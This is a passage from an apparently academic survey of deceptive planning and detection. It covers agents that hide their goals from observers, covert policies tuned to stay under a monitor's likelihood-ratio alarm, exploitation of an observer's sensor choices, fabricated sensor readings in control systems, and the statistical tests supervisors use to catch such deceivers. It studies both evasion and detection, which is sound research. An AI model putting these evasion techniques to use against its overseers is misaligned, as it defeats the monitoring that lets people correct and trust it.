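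On two grids, they compared these policies with the methods for passive observers and with a conservative planner, which prepares for the worst obstacle at every step. Each agent followed its policy until the observer intervened and then took the shortest remaining route. On the first grid, the new policies beat the passive-observer methods when the intervention came in steps 1 to 5, and matched or beat the conservative planner. The researchers call such a period the critical deception window, because the agent's position during it strongly affects both the observer's belief and the cost of an obstacle. Outside this window, the passive-observer methods did better, probably because they mostly took the shortest route.

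On the second grid, the window ran from step 19 to step 30. Throughout the window, the new policies beat the older method of feigning interest in a decoy. But the older method of keeping all goals equally likely overtook them after step 26, so the claimed advantage does not hold even for the whole window.

This observer does not give its best reply. It chooses only where to put the obstacle, because the experimenters set the time, and it never revises its formula for beliefs in response to an agent that exploits that formula. An observer that could choose the time would have good reason to wait until the feint was over, if an obstacle could still do harm then. Of the planners compared, only the conservative one guarantees a result against such an observer, and its paths are long. When a parameter that controls path length is low, the new policies are close to the conservative ones.

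### Observers who look in the wrong place

*Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (Karabag, Milzman and Topcu, 2025) models an observer that has limited sensors and allocates its attention rationally. At each step, the observer chooses sensors that reduce its uncertainty about the state, giving most weight to states where a wrong action would cause a large loss. If the weighted uncertainty never exceeds c, the observer's expected loss compared with perfect information is at most c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. This bound is 100c when γ = 0.99.

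The bound holds only if the observer's initial belief is accurate and the other player follows the policy the observer expects. The observer expects the equilibrium policy, which neither player could gain by departing from if both saw everything. A deceiver who knows the observer's readings can exploit this expectation, and the researchers prove that their method for doing this never leaves the deceiver worse off than the equilibrium would.

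Their main test takes place on an 11-by-11 grid. A defender moves along the top row, and an attacker tries to reach that row as far from the defender as possible. The defender can use one sensor per step, for either the attacker's horizontal or its vertical position, and each sensor is right 70 per cent of the time. The defender's return is minus the final distance, discounted for time:

| Defender's information | Attacker's policy | Defender's return |
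|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Equilibrium | −0.894 |
| One sensor per step | Equilibrium | −0.958 |
| One sensor per step | Exploits the defender's belief | −2.876 |

The last two figures are averages over 1,000 runs. Poor sensors account for 0.064 of the defender's loss, and a wrong assumption about the attacker accounts for a further 1.918, about 30 times as much. The defender expects the attacker not to move sideways early on, because a defender who could see that movement would follow it. It therefore watches the vertical position and misses the attacker's sideways drift. When it later checks the horizontal position, the sensor is usually right, but the defender treats the unexpected reading as noise.

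In a smaller example from the same work, the observer never recovers. At the start the opponent goes left or right, and the observer expects right, which is slightly worse for the observer. One sensor distinguishes left from right and the other distinguishes up from down. The observer is already certain of the side, so it always uses the up-down sensor. If the opponent goes left, every reading fits the false belief and the observer chooses the wrong action forever. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 per cent difference between the sides, its return falls from 8.1 to zero. The observer updates its belief from sensor readings but not from rewards, so the belief stays the same however many times it receives zero reward.

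A player who sees the state and follows its equilibrium policy has a guaranteed return against any opponent. The results above show that the player loses this guarantee if it has to infer the state and does so by assuming that the opponent also follows the equilibrium. In 100 randomly generated games, Karabag and colleagues found that exploiting the observer's beliefs helped the deceiver under every method they tried for choosing sensors.

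The deceiver needs to know a great deal to do this, including what the observer's sensors report. It also plans only one step ahead, so it misses the trick in the left-right example. Planning two steps ahead would reveal it, but computation grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### When the players have different games in mind

A Bayesian game is a standard way to model a player's ignorance. Each player has a type, such as a goal or a set of abilities, that the other players can't see. But all players know the list of possible types, so an observer can never meet an ability it had not considered. Hypergames drop this requirement. Each player has its own model of the game, and one player may know that another's model is wrong.

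Kulkarni and Fu (2021), in *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception*, consider an observer who does not know all of the deceiver's possible actions but sees each action as it is played and updates its model when a new one appears. In their four-state example, the deceiver wins by reaching s0. At s2 the observer can choose b1, which leads to s1, or b2, which keeps the game away from s1. From s1 the deceiver can reach s0, but only with an action the observer does not know about.

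An observer who knew about that action would always choose b2, and the deceiver would never win. An observer unaware of it regards both choices as safe. If the observer chooses between them with equal probability, the chance that it has not chosen b1 after ten visits is about one in 1,000, and this chance approaches zero as the game continues. The deceiver must not use the hidden action anywhere else, because the observer would then learn about it and avoid b1.

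Kulkarni and Fu prove that deception can help a player who wants to win with probability one, as the deceiver does here, but cannot help a player who must win in every possible run. An observer who chose b2 every time would never lose, even if its reasons were mistaken. The deceiver's guarantee therefore depends on the observer choosing b1 with nonzero probability.

*Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Shi, Han and Fu, 2023) extends the idea to stochastic games in which both players move at once. Its example is football on a 3-by-5 grid, where one player has a hidden ability to move two squares down in a single step. The deceiver begins with the equilibrium policy of the game the observer has in mind and later switches once to a policy that may use the hidden move. The observer can detect the switch before the deceiver uses that move, because play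 no longer follows the expected probabilities.

The deceiver therefore has to estimate how long the observer will take to notice, and plan for the period when the observer knows that something is wrong but not what. Shi and colleagues' plan maximises a lower bound on the benefit of deception without predicting the observer's behaviour in that period. The benefit is measured against a game in which the observer knew about the hidden move from the start.

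In both models, the deceiver knows the true game and exactly which actions the observer is unaware of. If the observer already knew about the hidden action and hid that knowledge, it could choose b2 every time, and the deceiver would wait at s2 in vain.

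## Whether the observer knows the deceiver's method

Concealment guarantees based on divergence from a reference policy hold even if the observer knows the deceiver's policy. Their error bounds apply to every test, including a likelihood-ratio test by an observer who has the full policy. A deceiver that relies on the observer's ignorance of its method, however, loses its protection when the observer learns that method.

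### A cap on the probability of detection

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Planning against Imperfect Observers*, adopt the informed observer deliberately. Their agent maximises its reward while limiting how often a likelihood-ratio test would expose it. If D(y) and R(y) are the probabilities of the observer's record y under the deceiver's policy and the reference policy, the constraint is

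Pr{ ln[D(y)/R(y)] > τ } ≤ d,

where τ is the observer's threshold, d is the highest acceptable probability of detection, and the deceiver's policy generates y. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a real observer would not know D and might perform worse, but they want a strong guarantee. They also point out that researchers who design communication channels to leak as little information as possible commonly make the same assumption.

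This constraint limits the probability of detection directly, so it lets a deceiver do something in a few runs that proves it is not obedient, such as taking the tunnel that an obedient agent never uses. A cap on KL divergence would rule this out, because any chance of taking that tunnel makes the divergence infinite.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid where three unreliable sensors watch the agent, with τ = 3 and d = 0.2. Without the constraint, the best deterministic policy had a detection probability of about 99 per cent. With it, the probability fell to between 9 and 17 per cent, depending on how random the agent's movements were, and the agent lost between 7 and 17 per cent of its expected reward. They searched only policies that depend on the current state, although they prove that policies with memory can do better.

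The guarantee is narrower than it appears from these figures, because it fixes the observer's alarm threshold as well as what the observer knows. Every record that triggers the alarm is at least e³, or about 20, times as probable under the deceiver's policy as under the reference. If such records appear in at most 20 per cent of deceptive runs, they appear in at most 1 per cent of honest ones. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent is small, although Ma and colleagues say the threshold models a detector that tolerates a relatively large one.

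An observer who tolerates more false alarms can lower the threshold. For any test with false-alarm probability f, the constraint implies only that

detection probability ≤ d + e^τ f.

With the published settings, the limit is 40 per cent when f is 1 per cent and reaches 100 per cent when f is about 4 per cent. For larger f, the constraint guarantees nothing. The constraint also applies only to the ratio for the whole record, so an observer who checks the ratio after every step might raise the alarm partway through a run that looks innocent by the end.

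### What ignorance costs the observer

An observer who does not know the deceiver's policy can list possible policies and test for all of them together. Let D₁, D₂ and so on be the path distributions of the policies on the list, with positive weights w₁, w₂ and so on that sum to one. The observer computes the weighted average

M(x) = Σ wᵢ Dᵢ(x)

and uses M(x)/R(x) as its likelihood ratio. This is a mixture test. If the deceiver's true distribution D is on the list with weight w, then M(x) is at least w D(x), because the other terms cannot be negative. Taking logarithms gives

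ln[M(x)/R(x)] ≥ ln[D(x)/R(x)] − ln(1/w).

The observer therefore loses at most ln(1/w) nats of evidence compared with an informed observer, on every record, not just on average. This bound does not grow with the length of the record.

The test also limits false alarms. Under the reference policy, M(x)/R(x) averages at most one, so it exceeds 10,000 with probability at most one in 10,000. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the ratio ever exceeds 10,000 is also at most one in 10,000, however long the observer watches an honest agent.

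With 1,000 equally weighted policies, the mixture test loses at most ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, of evidence relative to an observer who knows the deceiver's policy. At an evidence rate of 0.01 nats per step, the informed observer needs about 920 steps to accumulate 9.2 nats, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 10,000. The mixture test needs at most about 690 more steps.

The observer's list of candidate policies need not include the deceiver's true policy, but it does need one close to it. In the repeated four-state example, the deceiver raises the probability of s3 from 0.1 to 0.145, which gives an informed observer 0.010 nats per step. If the observer tests only for a deceiver that reaches s3 with probability 0.2, the average evidence per step is slightly negative, and the observer may never detect the actual deceiver. Adding a candidate with probability 0.15 to the list gives the observer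 0.0099 nats per step.

In this example, the observer can even spread its weight over every possible probability of s3. With Krichevsky–Trofimov weights, a standard choice, the loss after n steps is at most ½ ln n + ln 2. This bound is 4.1 nats after 1,000 steps and 5.3 nats after 10,000, when an informed observer would have about 100 nats of evidence.

Complete ignorance of the deceiver's method delays detection far more in a larger environment. Consider an agent that keeps moving around a 20-by-20 grid, with four possible next cells from each cell. Its behaviour has 1,200 free probabilities, three per cell, and having to learn each one reduces the observer's evidence by about half the logarithm of the number of visits to that cell. If evidence accumulates at 0.01 nats per step, it exceeds the total reduction only after roughly 400,000 steps.

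An observer who knows how the deceiver plans, but not its goal, can solve the deceiver's planning problem with each of the 400 cells as the target and, say, ten levels of required success for each. This gives 4,000 candidate policies and a loss of at most 8.3 nats, or about 830 steps. Knowing the planning method can thus save the observer hundreds of thousands of steps.

If evidence keeps accumulating, not knowing the deceiver's method only delays detection, but if the total evidence is finite, the observer may lose all of it. Suppose an honest courier chooses one of 1,000 routes at random each day, while a deceptive courier always takes the same secret route. On the first day, an observer who knows the secret route can watch for it, with a false-alarm probability of one in 1,000 and no misses. The total evidence that day is 6.9 nats. An observer who considers every route equally likely to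 be the secret one learns nothing that day about whether the courier is deceptive, because averaging over the possible secret routes gives each route the same probability as the honest courier's random choice.

On the second day the courier repeats the route. An honest courier would do so with probability one in 1,000, so the uninformed observer now has 6.9 nats of evidence and the informed observer has 13.8. The gap is exactly ln(1/w) and remains constant. Not knowing the method delays detection by one day for this observer, but it would have protected a courier who made only one delivery.

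### Tests that need only the reference

Statisticians have studied how quickly an observer can reject a reference model without specifying an alternative. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (Sethi, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who watches a Markov chain, the random sequence of states that an MDP produces once the policy is fixed. The observer may stop at any time and declare that the chain does not belong to a set of acceptable chains. The probability of a false alarm must be at most δ, however long the test runs, and the test must eventually detect every chain in a specified set of alternatives.

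They prove that when the true chain is Q, any such test needs an average of at least

ln(1/δ) / D(Q) − constant

steps. D(Q) is the evidence rate of Q relative to the acceptable chain that resembles it most closely, and the constant depends on how quickly Q forgets its starting point and how rare its rarest state is. They also construct a test whose average stopping time approaches ln(1/δ)/D(Q) as δ tends to zero, even though the observer does not know Q in advance. If the reference policy is the only acceptable one, D(Q) is the evidence rate that an informed observer would use. In the limit, therefore, the uninformed observer needs no more time than the informed one.

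In that limit, the extra evidence needed by an observer who does not know the deceiver's method is a negligible share of the total, but it can be a large share at practical false-alarm probabilities. When the false-alarm probability δ is 1/10,000, a loss of 6.9 nats raises the required evidence from 9.2 nats to 16.1, an increase of 75 per cent. The increase falls below 8 per cent only when δ is about 10⁻⁴⁰, which is lower than any supervisor needs.

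Loose instructions hide a deceiver more effectively than a secret policy does, because they leave the observer uncertain about what counts as honest. The deceiver in the earlier example reaches s3 with probability 0.145. If the only acceptable probability is 0.1, the evidence rate is 0.010 nats per step. If any probability from 0.1 to 0.12 is acceptable, the rate falls to 0.0028, and the leading term of the detection time is about 3.6 times as long. If the acceptable range extends to 0.15, it includes the deceiver's probability, and no test can distinguish the deceiver from an honest agent.

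Sethi and colleagues require an ergodic chain with finitely many states and the same transition probabilities at every step. Ergodic here means that the chain can reach every state from every other and does not cycle with a fixed period. A deceiver that departs briefly from the reference policy and then copies it forever does not meet these conditions. If the total evidence it produces is finite, no test can guarantee eventual detection while keeping false alarms arbitrarily rare.

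Sethi and colleagues describe the closest earlier test, by Fields and colleagues (2025), as comparing a single known chain with everything else. The test replaces the unknown alternative with an estimate from the data, and its analysis assumes that likelihood ratios stay within a fixed bound. The newer analysis doesn't need that condition.

Other methods detect a change from normal to abnormal behaviour without a formula for either. Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh (2025), in *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels*, train a model on pairs of consecutive states to estimate how the log-probability of the next state varies with that state. Their version of CUSUM compares these estimates for normal and abnormal behaviour. For chains that converge to their long-run distribution at a uniform rate from any starting state, they prove that the mean time to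 a false alarm grows at least exponentially with the threshold, and they give an asymptotic upper bound on the detection delay. However, the comparison needs samples of behaviour after the change, which an observer who has never caught a deceiver may not have.

*Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel* (2022) gives a method that compares samples directly and needs no prior information about the transition probabilities before or after the change. Under the same uniform condition, the method has a proven upper bound on the average detection delay and a lower bound on the average time between false alarms. A supervisor can therefore detect some departures from the reference policy without specifying that policy.

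### Disclosing an obfuscation rule

Researchers still plan against an assumed observer. Guralnik (2026), for example, plans an agent's movements together with the belief of a passive observer who uses Bayesian inference. Such a plan can fail completely if the real observer knows the rule used to produce it.

In the earlier example, goal A lies nine squares west and one north of the start, and goal B lies nine squares east and one north. Suppose the agent always walks three squares towards the wrong goal and one north, then turns back towards its real goal. An agent bound for A starts east, and after four moves the cost-based observer with α = 2 gives A a probability of only 5 per cent. An agent bound for B starts west and misleads the same observer equally well. But an observer who knows the rule can identify the goal with certainty from the first step, because only an agent bound for A starts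 east.

The agent can protect itself by choosing its first direction at random. Let it start east with probability a when its goal is A and with probability b when its goal is B. If the goals are equally likely beforehand, an informed observer who sees it start east believes that the goal is A with probability a/(a + b). This remains 50 per cent only if a = b. More generally, Bayes' rule gives

P(G | path) = P(G) P(path | G) / P(path),

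so a path leaves the observer's belief unchanged only if its probability is the same for every goal that the observer considers possible. To survive disclosure completely, the method must produce the same distribution of observed paths for every goal.

When the two goals' path distributions differ slightly, the bounds from the reference-policy view apply again. If the goals are equally likely, the observer's best guess is right with probability (1 + total variation)/2. If the KL divergence between the distributions is 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to 0.1, so even an observer who knows the deceiver's method guesses correctly at most 55 per cent of the time.

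This protection against an informed observer makes the agent less reliable at deceiving a naive one. If the agent chooses its first direction with a fair coin, it starts towards the true goal on half its journeys, and in those cases the cost-based observer is 95 per cent sure of that goal after four moves. Whether the protection is worth this loss depends on how likely the observer is to learn the method.

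#### An observer who reruns the planner

An observer who has the planning software can run it with each possible goal and see which one reproduces the observed behaviour, without needing to analyse the rule. Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020), in *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, call a method secure if it withstands this attack, a definition they credit to a 2018 paper by Kulkarni and others.

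Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, propose a defence for agents whose observers have coarse sensors. At a port, for instance, the observer may learn that a ship took on a crate but not which crate. The planner randomly selects k possible goals, including the true one, and randomly picks one of them as a decoy. It plans for the decoy and finds a sequence of observations that is consistent with all k goals. It then replaces the decoy's plan with one that reaches the true goal but produces the same observations.

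Rerunning the program can now reveal the decoy, but the decoy is no more likely than the other selected goals to be the true one. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book presenting the same procedure, states that even an adversary with unlimited computing power can infer the true goal with probability at most 1/k if the goals are independent.

The calculation also requires the goals to be equally likely beforehand. If there are two goals and the adversary is already 90 per cent sure of one, observations that fit both equally well leave it 90 per cent sure. The procedure reveals nothing, but the adversary's chance of guessing the goal correctly is still well above one half.

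A fallback in the procedure can also leak information. When no plan suits the selected goals, the planner tries another set that includes the true goal. Suppose there are three equally likely goals, k is 2, and goal 1 can be paired with goal 2 or goal 3, but goals 2 and 3 cannot be paired with each other. An agent with goal 2 always uses the pair {1, 2}, while an agent with goal 1 uses it only half the time. An adversary who sees behaviour consistent with {1, 2} can therefore assign goal 2 a probability of two thirds instead of one half. Independence of the goals does not prevent this. To prevent it, the planner would have to choose among the workable sets with probabilities that kept the observed behaviour equally likely for each goal.

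#### Routes that survive disclosure

Coarse sensors make concealment easier, because different plans can look identical from beginning to end. An observer who sees every position can eventually tell routes to different goals apart, because those routes must separate at some point. Bernardini and colleagues ask how close the agent can get to its goal before an observer who knows all the possible routes can be certain where the agent is going.

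The distances between goals provably limit how close the agent can get to its goal before revealing it, however long a route it is willing to take. Goals A and B are 18 squares apart, and the best routes to them go one square north together and then separate. The next move reveals the goal with eight moves left. A longer shared detour would bring the agent closer to one goal but farther from the other, so it could not reduce the number of moves left in the worst case.

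Adding a goal C, nine squares east and one south of the start, changes the result. B and C are close enough that the routes to them can be identical until the last move. Some journeys to B or C also hide A by first going to the square next to A and then turning back, so an agent approaching A might still be going elsewhere. The observer can't be certain of any goal before the agent arrives, but the diverted journeys to B or C take 28 moves instead of 10.

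A comparison with an earlier method, by Keren and others, shows why the planner must design the routes jointly. The earlier method maximised the number of actions before each goal became clear, but treated each goal separately. On a 10-by-10 grid with four goals, that number fell to zero for one goal once the observer had learned the routes. A jointly designed set of routes with the same cost limit kept it at four.

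The observer can still learn something under this guarantee. In the example with C, suppose the goals are equally likely and journeys to B and to C each take the detour half the time. When the agent heads west, an informed observer's belief in A rises from 33 to 50 per cent. To prevent any increase, every journey to B or C would have to begin with the detour.

### Secret methods and secret keys

Cryptographers have long distrusted protection that depends on a secret method. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the system, as long as the key stayed secret. A key is easier to replace than a method, and fewer people need to know it.

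Christian Cachin's *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (1998) applies this principle to steganography, which hides a message inside innocent-looking data, such as a photograph. Cachin's observer knows how the sender hides messages and how innocent data are distributed, but not the key that the sender shares with the recipient. Cachin calls a method ε-secure if the KL divergence of the distribution of innocent data from that of data with hidden messages is at most ε.

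Cachin puts the innocent distribution first, so in the notation used for MDPs his measure is KL(R‖D), whereas Karabag and colleagues minimise KL(D‖R). If KL(R‖D) is ε nats, an observer who never makes a false accusation must miss a hidden message with probability at least exp(−ε). This bound equals the true miss probability in the variation on the four-state example where an obedient agent never reaches s3, even though KL(D‖R) is infinite in that variation.

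The informed observer of the MDP guarantees knows more than Kerckhoffs's enemy, because it knows the deceiver's full policy, including any choice the deceiver made secretly before starting. For the courier with 1,000 routes, the secret route acts as a key. An observer who knows only that the courier drew a route at random sees nothing unusual on the first day, while the informed observer's total evidence is already 6.9 nats. A guarantee in Cachin's style would average over the possible routes and give a divergence of zero for a single delivery. If the courier used the same route twice, the divergence would become infinite, because an honest courier would usually take two different routes, which the repeating courier never does. Swapping the two distributions would make it 6.9 nats.

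## Whether the dynamics are known

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the deceiver and the observer both know the environment's dynamics exactly. In practice, each has to estimate them from limited data. Errors in the deceiver's estimate usually give the observer more evidence of deception, while errors in the observer's estimate hide the deceiver's departures from expected behavior.

### What an inaccurate model costs the deceiver

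A deceiver that only chooses actions does not have to imitate the environment, because the environment produces the next state. A wrong model harms the deceiver by leading it to choose the wrong policy. In the four-state example, suppose it believes that the reference action β leads to s3 with probability 0.1, but the true probability is 0.05. It takes γ 11 per cent of the time, as before, and expects to reach s3 with probability 0.2 and a divergence of 0.044 nats. In fact it reaches s3 with probability 0.16 and its divergence is 0.077 nats, so it falls short of its target and is easier to detect than it planned.

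The cost can be much higher for a deceiver that has to write the observer's record itself, for example by replacing sensor readings. Suppose that an event appears in honest readings with probability p. The deceiver watches m honest readings, calculates the observed frequency p̂, and then fabricates readings in which the event has probability p̂. If the error is small, each fabricated reading produces about

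(p̂ − p)² / [2p(1 − p)]

nats of evidence. The average squared error of a frequency from m samples is p(1 − p)/m, so p cancels and each reading costs 1/(2m) on average. If the deceiver uses the same estimate n times, the expected total is n/(2m).

With m = 100 and n = 1,000 the total is 5 nats, where the Bretagnolle-Huber bound on the error sum is only 0.003. This total is an average, and individual deceivers vary widely. About a quarter happen to obtain an estimate accurate enough to produce less than 0.5 nats, but no deceiver can tell whether its own estimate is that accurate. The calculation also assumes that the observer knows p̂. An observer who knows only that the deceiver worked from 100 samples has to average over the possible estimates, which reduces the expected evidence from 5 nats to 3.8.

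To keep the expected total evidence below 0.5 nats, the deceiver must watch at least as many honest readings as it will fabricate. Imitating a whole Markov chain requires far more observations. If the chain has d free probabilities, and the deceiver watches m honest steps before fabricating n, the expected evidence is about dn/(2m) nats, provided that the honest record contains every transition many times. The 20-by-20 grid from the previous section has 1,200 free probabilities, so to stay below the same limit, the deceiver would have to watch for at least 1,200 times as long as it meant to deceive.

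A deceiver that alters real readings instead of inventing them can sometimes stay hidden without knowing the system's dynamics. Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2024) prove in *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* that an attacker needs no model to stay hidden from every detector if the controlled system is incrementally stable, meaning that trajectories from different starting points converge.

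### Attackers who learn a plant before imitating it

Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, study a deceiver that has to fabricate readings. Its target is a machine, or plant, whose state x follows

next x = a·x + control input + noise.

The controller knows the gain a because it has run the plant for a long time. The attacker knows the form of the equation and the strength of the noise, but not a. For L steps, the attacker only watches the state and the control inputs. It then takes over both channels, drives the plant as it likes, and sends the controller readings from a simulated plant that uses its estimate â of the gain.

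To detect this, the controller subtracts from each reading the value it would expect without noise. In normal operation only the noise is left. During an attack the remainder also contains (â − a) times the fictitious state, which raises the remainder's variance. The controller raises the alarm if this variance, taken over the whole record, differs from its normal value by more than δ. Let P be the average squared size of the fictitious readings. In the limit of a long attack, the attacker escapes if (â − a)²P is less than δ and is caught if it is greater.

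If the attacker estimates the gain by least squares, its probability of escaping in this limit is at least

1 − 2/(1 + δ/P)^(L/2).

With δ/P = 0.1, the bound gives no guarantee for the first 14 steps of learning, but after 78 steps it guarantees the attacker at least a 95 per cent chance of escaping detection. In simulations, an attacker who had learned for eight steps escaped more often than one who recorded 20 steps of normal readings and replayed them.

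Khojasteh and colleagues also limit what any learning algorithm can achieve. If the gain is equally likely to lie anywhere between −R and R, the probability of escaping is at most

(I + 1) / log₂[R / √(δ/P)],

where I is the information, in bits, that the attacker's observations carry about the gain. This limit is loose. In the researchers' own numerical comparison R is 0.9 and δ/P is 0.11. An attacker who learned nothing and guessed a gain of zero would escape 37 per cent of the time, while the formula allows 69 per cent. Once the attacker has learned 0.44 bits, the limit reaches 100 per cent and no longer rules anything out.

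The attacker's guarantee has a different weakness, because it covers only the variance test. That test allows a discrepancy of δ however long it lasts, whereas a likelihood-ratio test accumulates the evidence over time. *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti, 2020) proves that the total evidence is the expected sum, over the attacked steps, of the squared error in the attacker's predictions, divided by twice the noise variance. If the noise variance is 1 and δ is 0.1, an attacker who only just passes the variance test produces 0.05 nats of evidence per step, or 40 nats over the 800 steps of the simulation. An informed observer would then be practically certain of the attack.

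The same result shows how much learning helps. The squared error of a least-squares estimate is about the noise variance divided by L times the average squared state. If the fictitious readings are as large as the real ones were, the noise variance and the average squared state cancel, and the attack produces an average of 1/(2L) nats per step, the same as for an estimated probability. A plant with M state variables has M² unknown gains, so the rate becomes M²/(2L).

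Rangi and colleagues measure the attacker's success by deception time, the time the controller needs to reach a decision with error probabilities of order ε log(1/ε). Their lower bound on the expected deception time is log(1/ε) divided by the average evidence per step. It holds for every detection strategy, and a sequential likelihood-ratio test matches it as ε tends to zero. If an attacker learned for 100 steps and produces an average of 0.005 nats of evidence per step, the bound at ε = 0.001 is about 1,380 steps. Learning for twice as long doubles the bound. They also prove that to deceive for D steps, the attacker must learn for a number of steps of order D/log(1/ε). This result assumes that the attacker's error shrinks at the usual rate, since an attacker who happened to guess the gains correctly would need no learning.

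Their simulations again use the variance test. The paper calls the false-alarm rate negligible based on a bound that, with the stated settings, allows a rate of up to 37.5 per cent. A direct calculation gives about 4.5 per cent.

### A signal that slows learning

The controller can try to stop the attacker from learning the gain. Khojasteh and colleagues propose adding a signal to the control input to make the gain harder to estimate. Engineers already use secret random signals as watermarks, which expose false readings that don't reflect them. A watermark does not work here because the attacker sees every control input and can feed it into its simulated plant.

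In a simulation with a gain of 1, they added random noise with a variance of 9 or 16 to the control input. For the same number of learning steps, the attacker escaped less often as the noise increased. They conclude that the noise hampered learning. Rangi and colleagues found the same pattern with a gain of 1.1 but attribute it to stronger control inputs, which make the fictitious readings larger and a given error in the gain easier to see.

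Neither explanation fits the plant they simulated. Added noise makes the state vary more, and the attacker learns the gain faster because it sees the input that caused the variation. Noise of variance 9 raises the average squared state from about 1 to 10 and reduces the squared error of the attacker's estimate by the same factor. The squared size of the fictitious readings also grows tenfold, so its product with the squared error, which determines whether the attacker escapes detection, should hardly change. The cause of the simulated improvement is therefore unclear. Khojasteh and colleagues warn that strong noise can speed up some learning algorithms.

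The defence that comes with a proof works in the opposite way, by keeping the controlled state closer to zero so that the attacker has less movement to learn from. Any added signal that does this lowers the upper bound on the attacker's probability of success. Lowering the bound does not necessarily lower the probability itself, especially since this bound is loose, but in a numerical example the attacker did escape less often, at a higher control cost. In plants with several state variables, the controller can also avoid inputs that excite every mode, so that the attacker cannot learn the modes that are not excited.

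Detection, by contrast, favors high control energy. Rangi and colleagues prove, under a condition on the control policy, that the control energy needed to expose an attacker within D steps is at least proportional to log(1/ε)/[(error of the attacker's estimate)² × D]. Halving the detection time doubles this minimum. Ideally, the controller would use little energy while the attacker was learning and more once the attack began, but it does not know when the attack begins, so they conclude that it must keep the energy high at every step. However, their bound treats the attacker's error as given, and constant high energy makes that error small.

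### Finite training data in a power grid

The operator of a power grid estimates the grid's state from noisy measurements. *Learning Requirements for Stealth Attacks* (Sun, Esnaola and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who adds random errors to these measurements. The attacker minimizes the sum of the information that the measurements still give the operator and the KL divergence of the altered measurements from normal ones. The best errors are correlated in the same way as the grid's normal fluctuations. An attacker who knows the grid's layout but not those correlations has to estimate them from samples of the grid's state.

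Sun and colleagues average the cost over all the training sets the attacker might have received. They derive an upper bound on this average and compare it with simulations on a standard 30-node test grid. The bound is tight when the training set is large, for both weakly and strongly correlated states.

When K is large and measurement noise is low, the excess over the best possible cost is approximately the number of unknown variances and correlations divided by 2K, which is the d/(2m) rule again. With 30 state variables there are 465 unknowns, and 1,000 samples leave an excess of about 0.23 nats per set of measurements. Not all of this excess is extra evidence, because the cost also counts the information that the operator keeps. Some of it may mean that a poorly trained attacker does less damage.

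### Planning with a simulator

A deceiver with a simulator can also do without an explicit model. In the 2023 method of Patil and colleagues, the deceiver simulates N continuations from its current state under the reference policy and weights each by exp(−cost/λ). It then samples one in proportion to its weight, takes that continuation's first action, and repeats the process at the next step. They prove that, for deterministic dynamics, the distribution of the deceiver's actions converges to the optimal one as N tends to infinity.

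The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it does not bound how far the deceiver falls short of the optimal balance between cost and concealment for any finite N. Patil and colleagues use 100,000 simulated paths per step in their example and leave the analysis of how many are needed to future work.

However, using too few samples does not necessarily expose the deceiver. With N = 1, it takes the action sampled from the reference policy, so it is perfectly hidden but does nothing to pursue its own goal. For larger N, its expected evidence at each step is at most the average KL divergence of the weights from equal weights, because choosing among the samples with equal probability is the same as following the reference policy. The deceiver can estimate this bound from its own simulations. Patil and colleagues in effect do this to plot the evidence over time, although their printed formula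 omits the logarithm. The bound holds even if the simulator predicts the consequences of actions badly, because the actions still come from the reference policy.

The deceiver's performance on its task suffers. Suppose that following the reference policy would achieve the deceiver's aim once in a million runs. A set of 100,000 simulated paths then has about a 90% chance of containing no success. In that case, if all failures score the same, the deceiver has no reason to prefer one path over another. Here, too, the method suits aims that the reference policy already achieves fairly often.

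### An observer with an estimated baseline

An observer who must estimate normal behaviour cannot detect departures smaller than the error in that estimate. If an event has probability p, the standard error of its frequency in m honest samples is √[p(1 − p)/m], so the smallest detectable departure is on the order of 1/√m.

In the repeated four-state example, the deceiver raises the probability of s3 from 0.1 to 0.145, which gives an observer who knows the honest value 0.010 nats per step for as long as it watches. Suppose instead that the observer has seen 100 honest steps. Its baseline has a standard error of 0.03, so the departure of 0.045 is only one and a half standard errors. Watching the deceiver for longer reveals the new frequency precisely but does nothing to improve the baseline. The evidence is approximately

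0.010 × nm/(n + m)

nats after n suspect steps, which never exceeds 0.010m. With 100 honest steps that is about 1 nat, and the observer's two error probabilities still sum to about 0.45 after unlimited watching. With 1,000 honest steps the ceiling is 10 nats.

With this ceiling, the square-root law no longer holds. If the observer's baseline never improves, a deceiver with a fixed limit on total evidence can take γ in the same small share of steps forever, so the number of departures grows in proportion to time.

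Uncertainty about a noise level has the same effect. Suppose an observer measures the variance of background noise to detect a hidden signal that raises it by 1 per cent. A million readings give the observer 25 nats if the normal variance is known exactly. But if the observer knows it only to within 5 per cent and the signal is always on, no number of readings will help, because slightly noisier background without a signal would produce readings with the same distribution.

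The deceiver is protected only while the observer has no readings that it knows were taken without deception. From m such readings, the observer can estimate the variance with a relative standard error of √(2/m). About 80,000 readings reduce this error to 0.5 per cent, half the size of the 1 per cent change. A deceiver that switches its signal on and off also gives the observer a comparison, because the variance then differs between periods, as it would not under steady noise. The observer remains ignorant permanently only if the noise level drifts. If it drifts by 1 per cent from day to day, the observer cannot use yesterday's calibration to detect a 1 per cent change today.

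A controller that keeps learning during an attack can also be misled. Khojasteh and colleagues discuss a controller that, like the attacker, does not know the plant's gain and has to learn it during operation. Once the attack begins, the controller's readings come from the attacker's simulated plant. Unless it detects the attack, it will learn the attacker's estimate of the gain and treat the false readings as normal.

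### False observations for a trained agent

In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) consider a victim that has learned a policy by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error for reward. The adversary leaves the victim's actions alone but replaces what it observes. An attack is ε-illusory if it minimises the victim's reward while keeping

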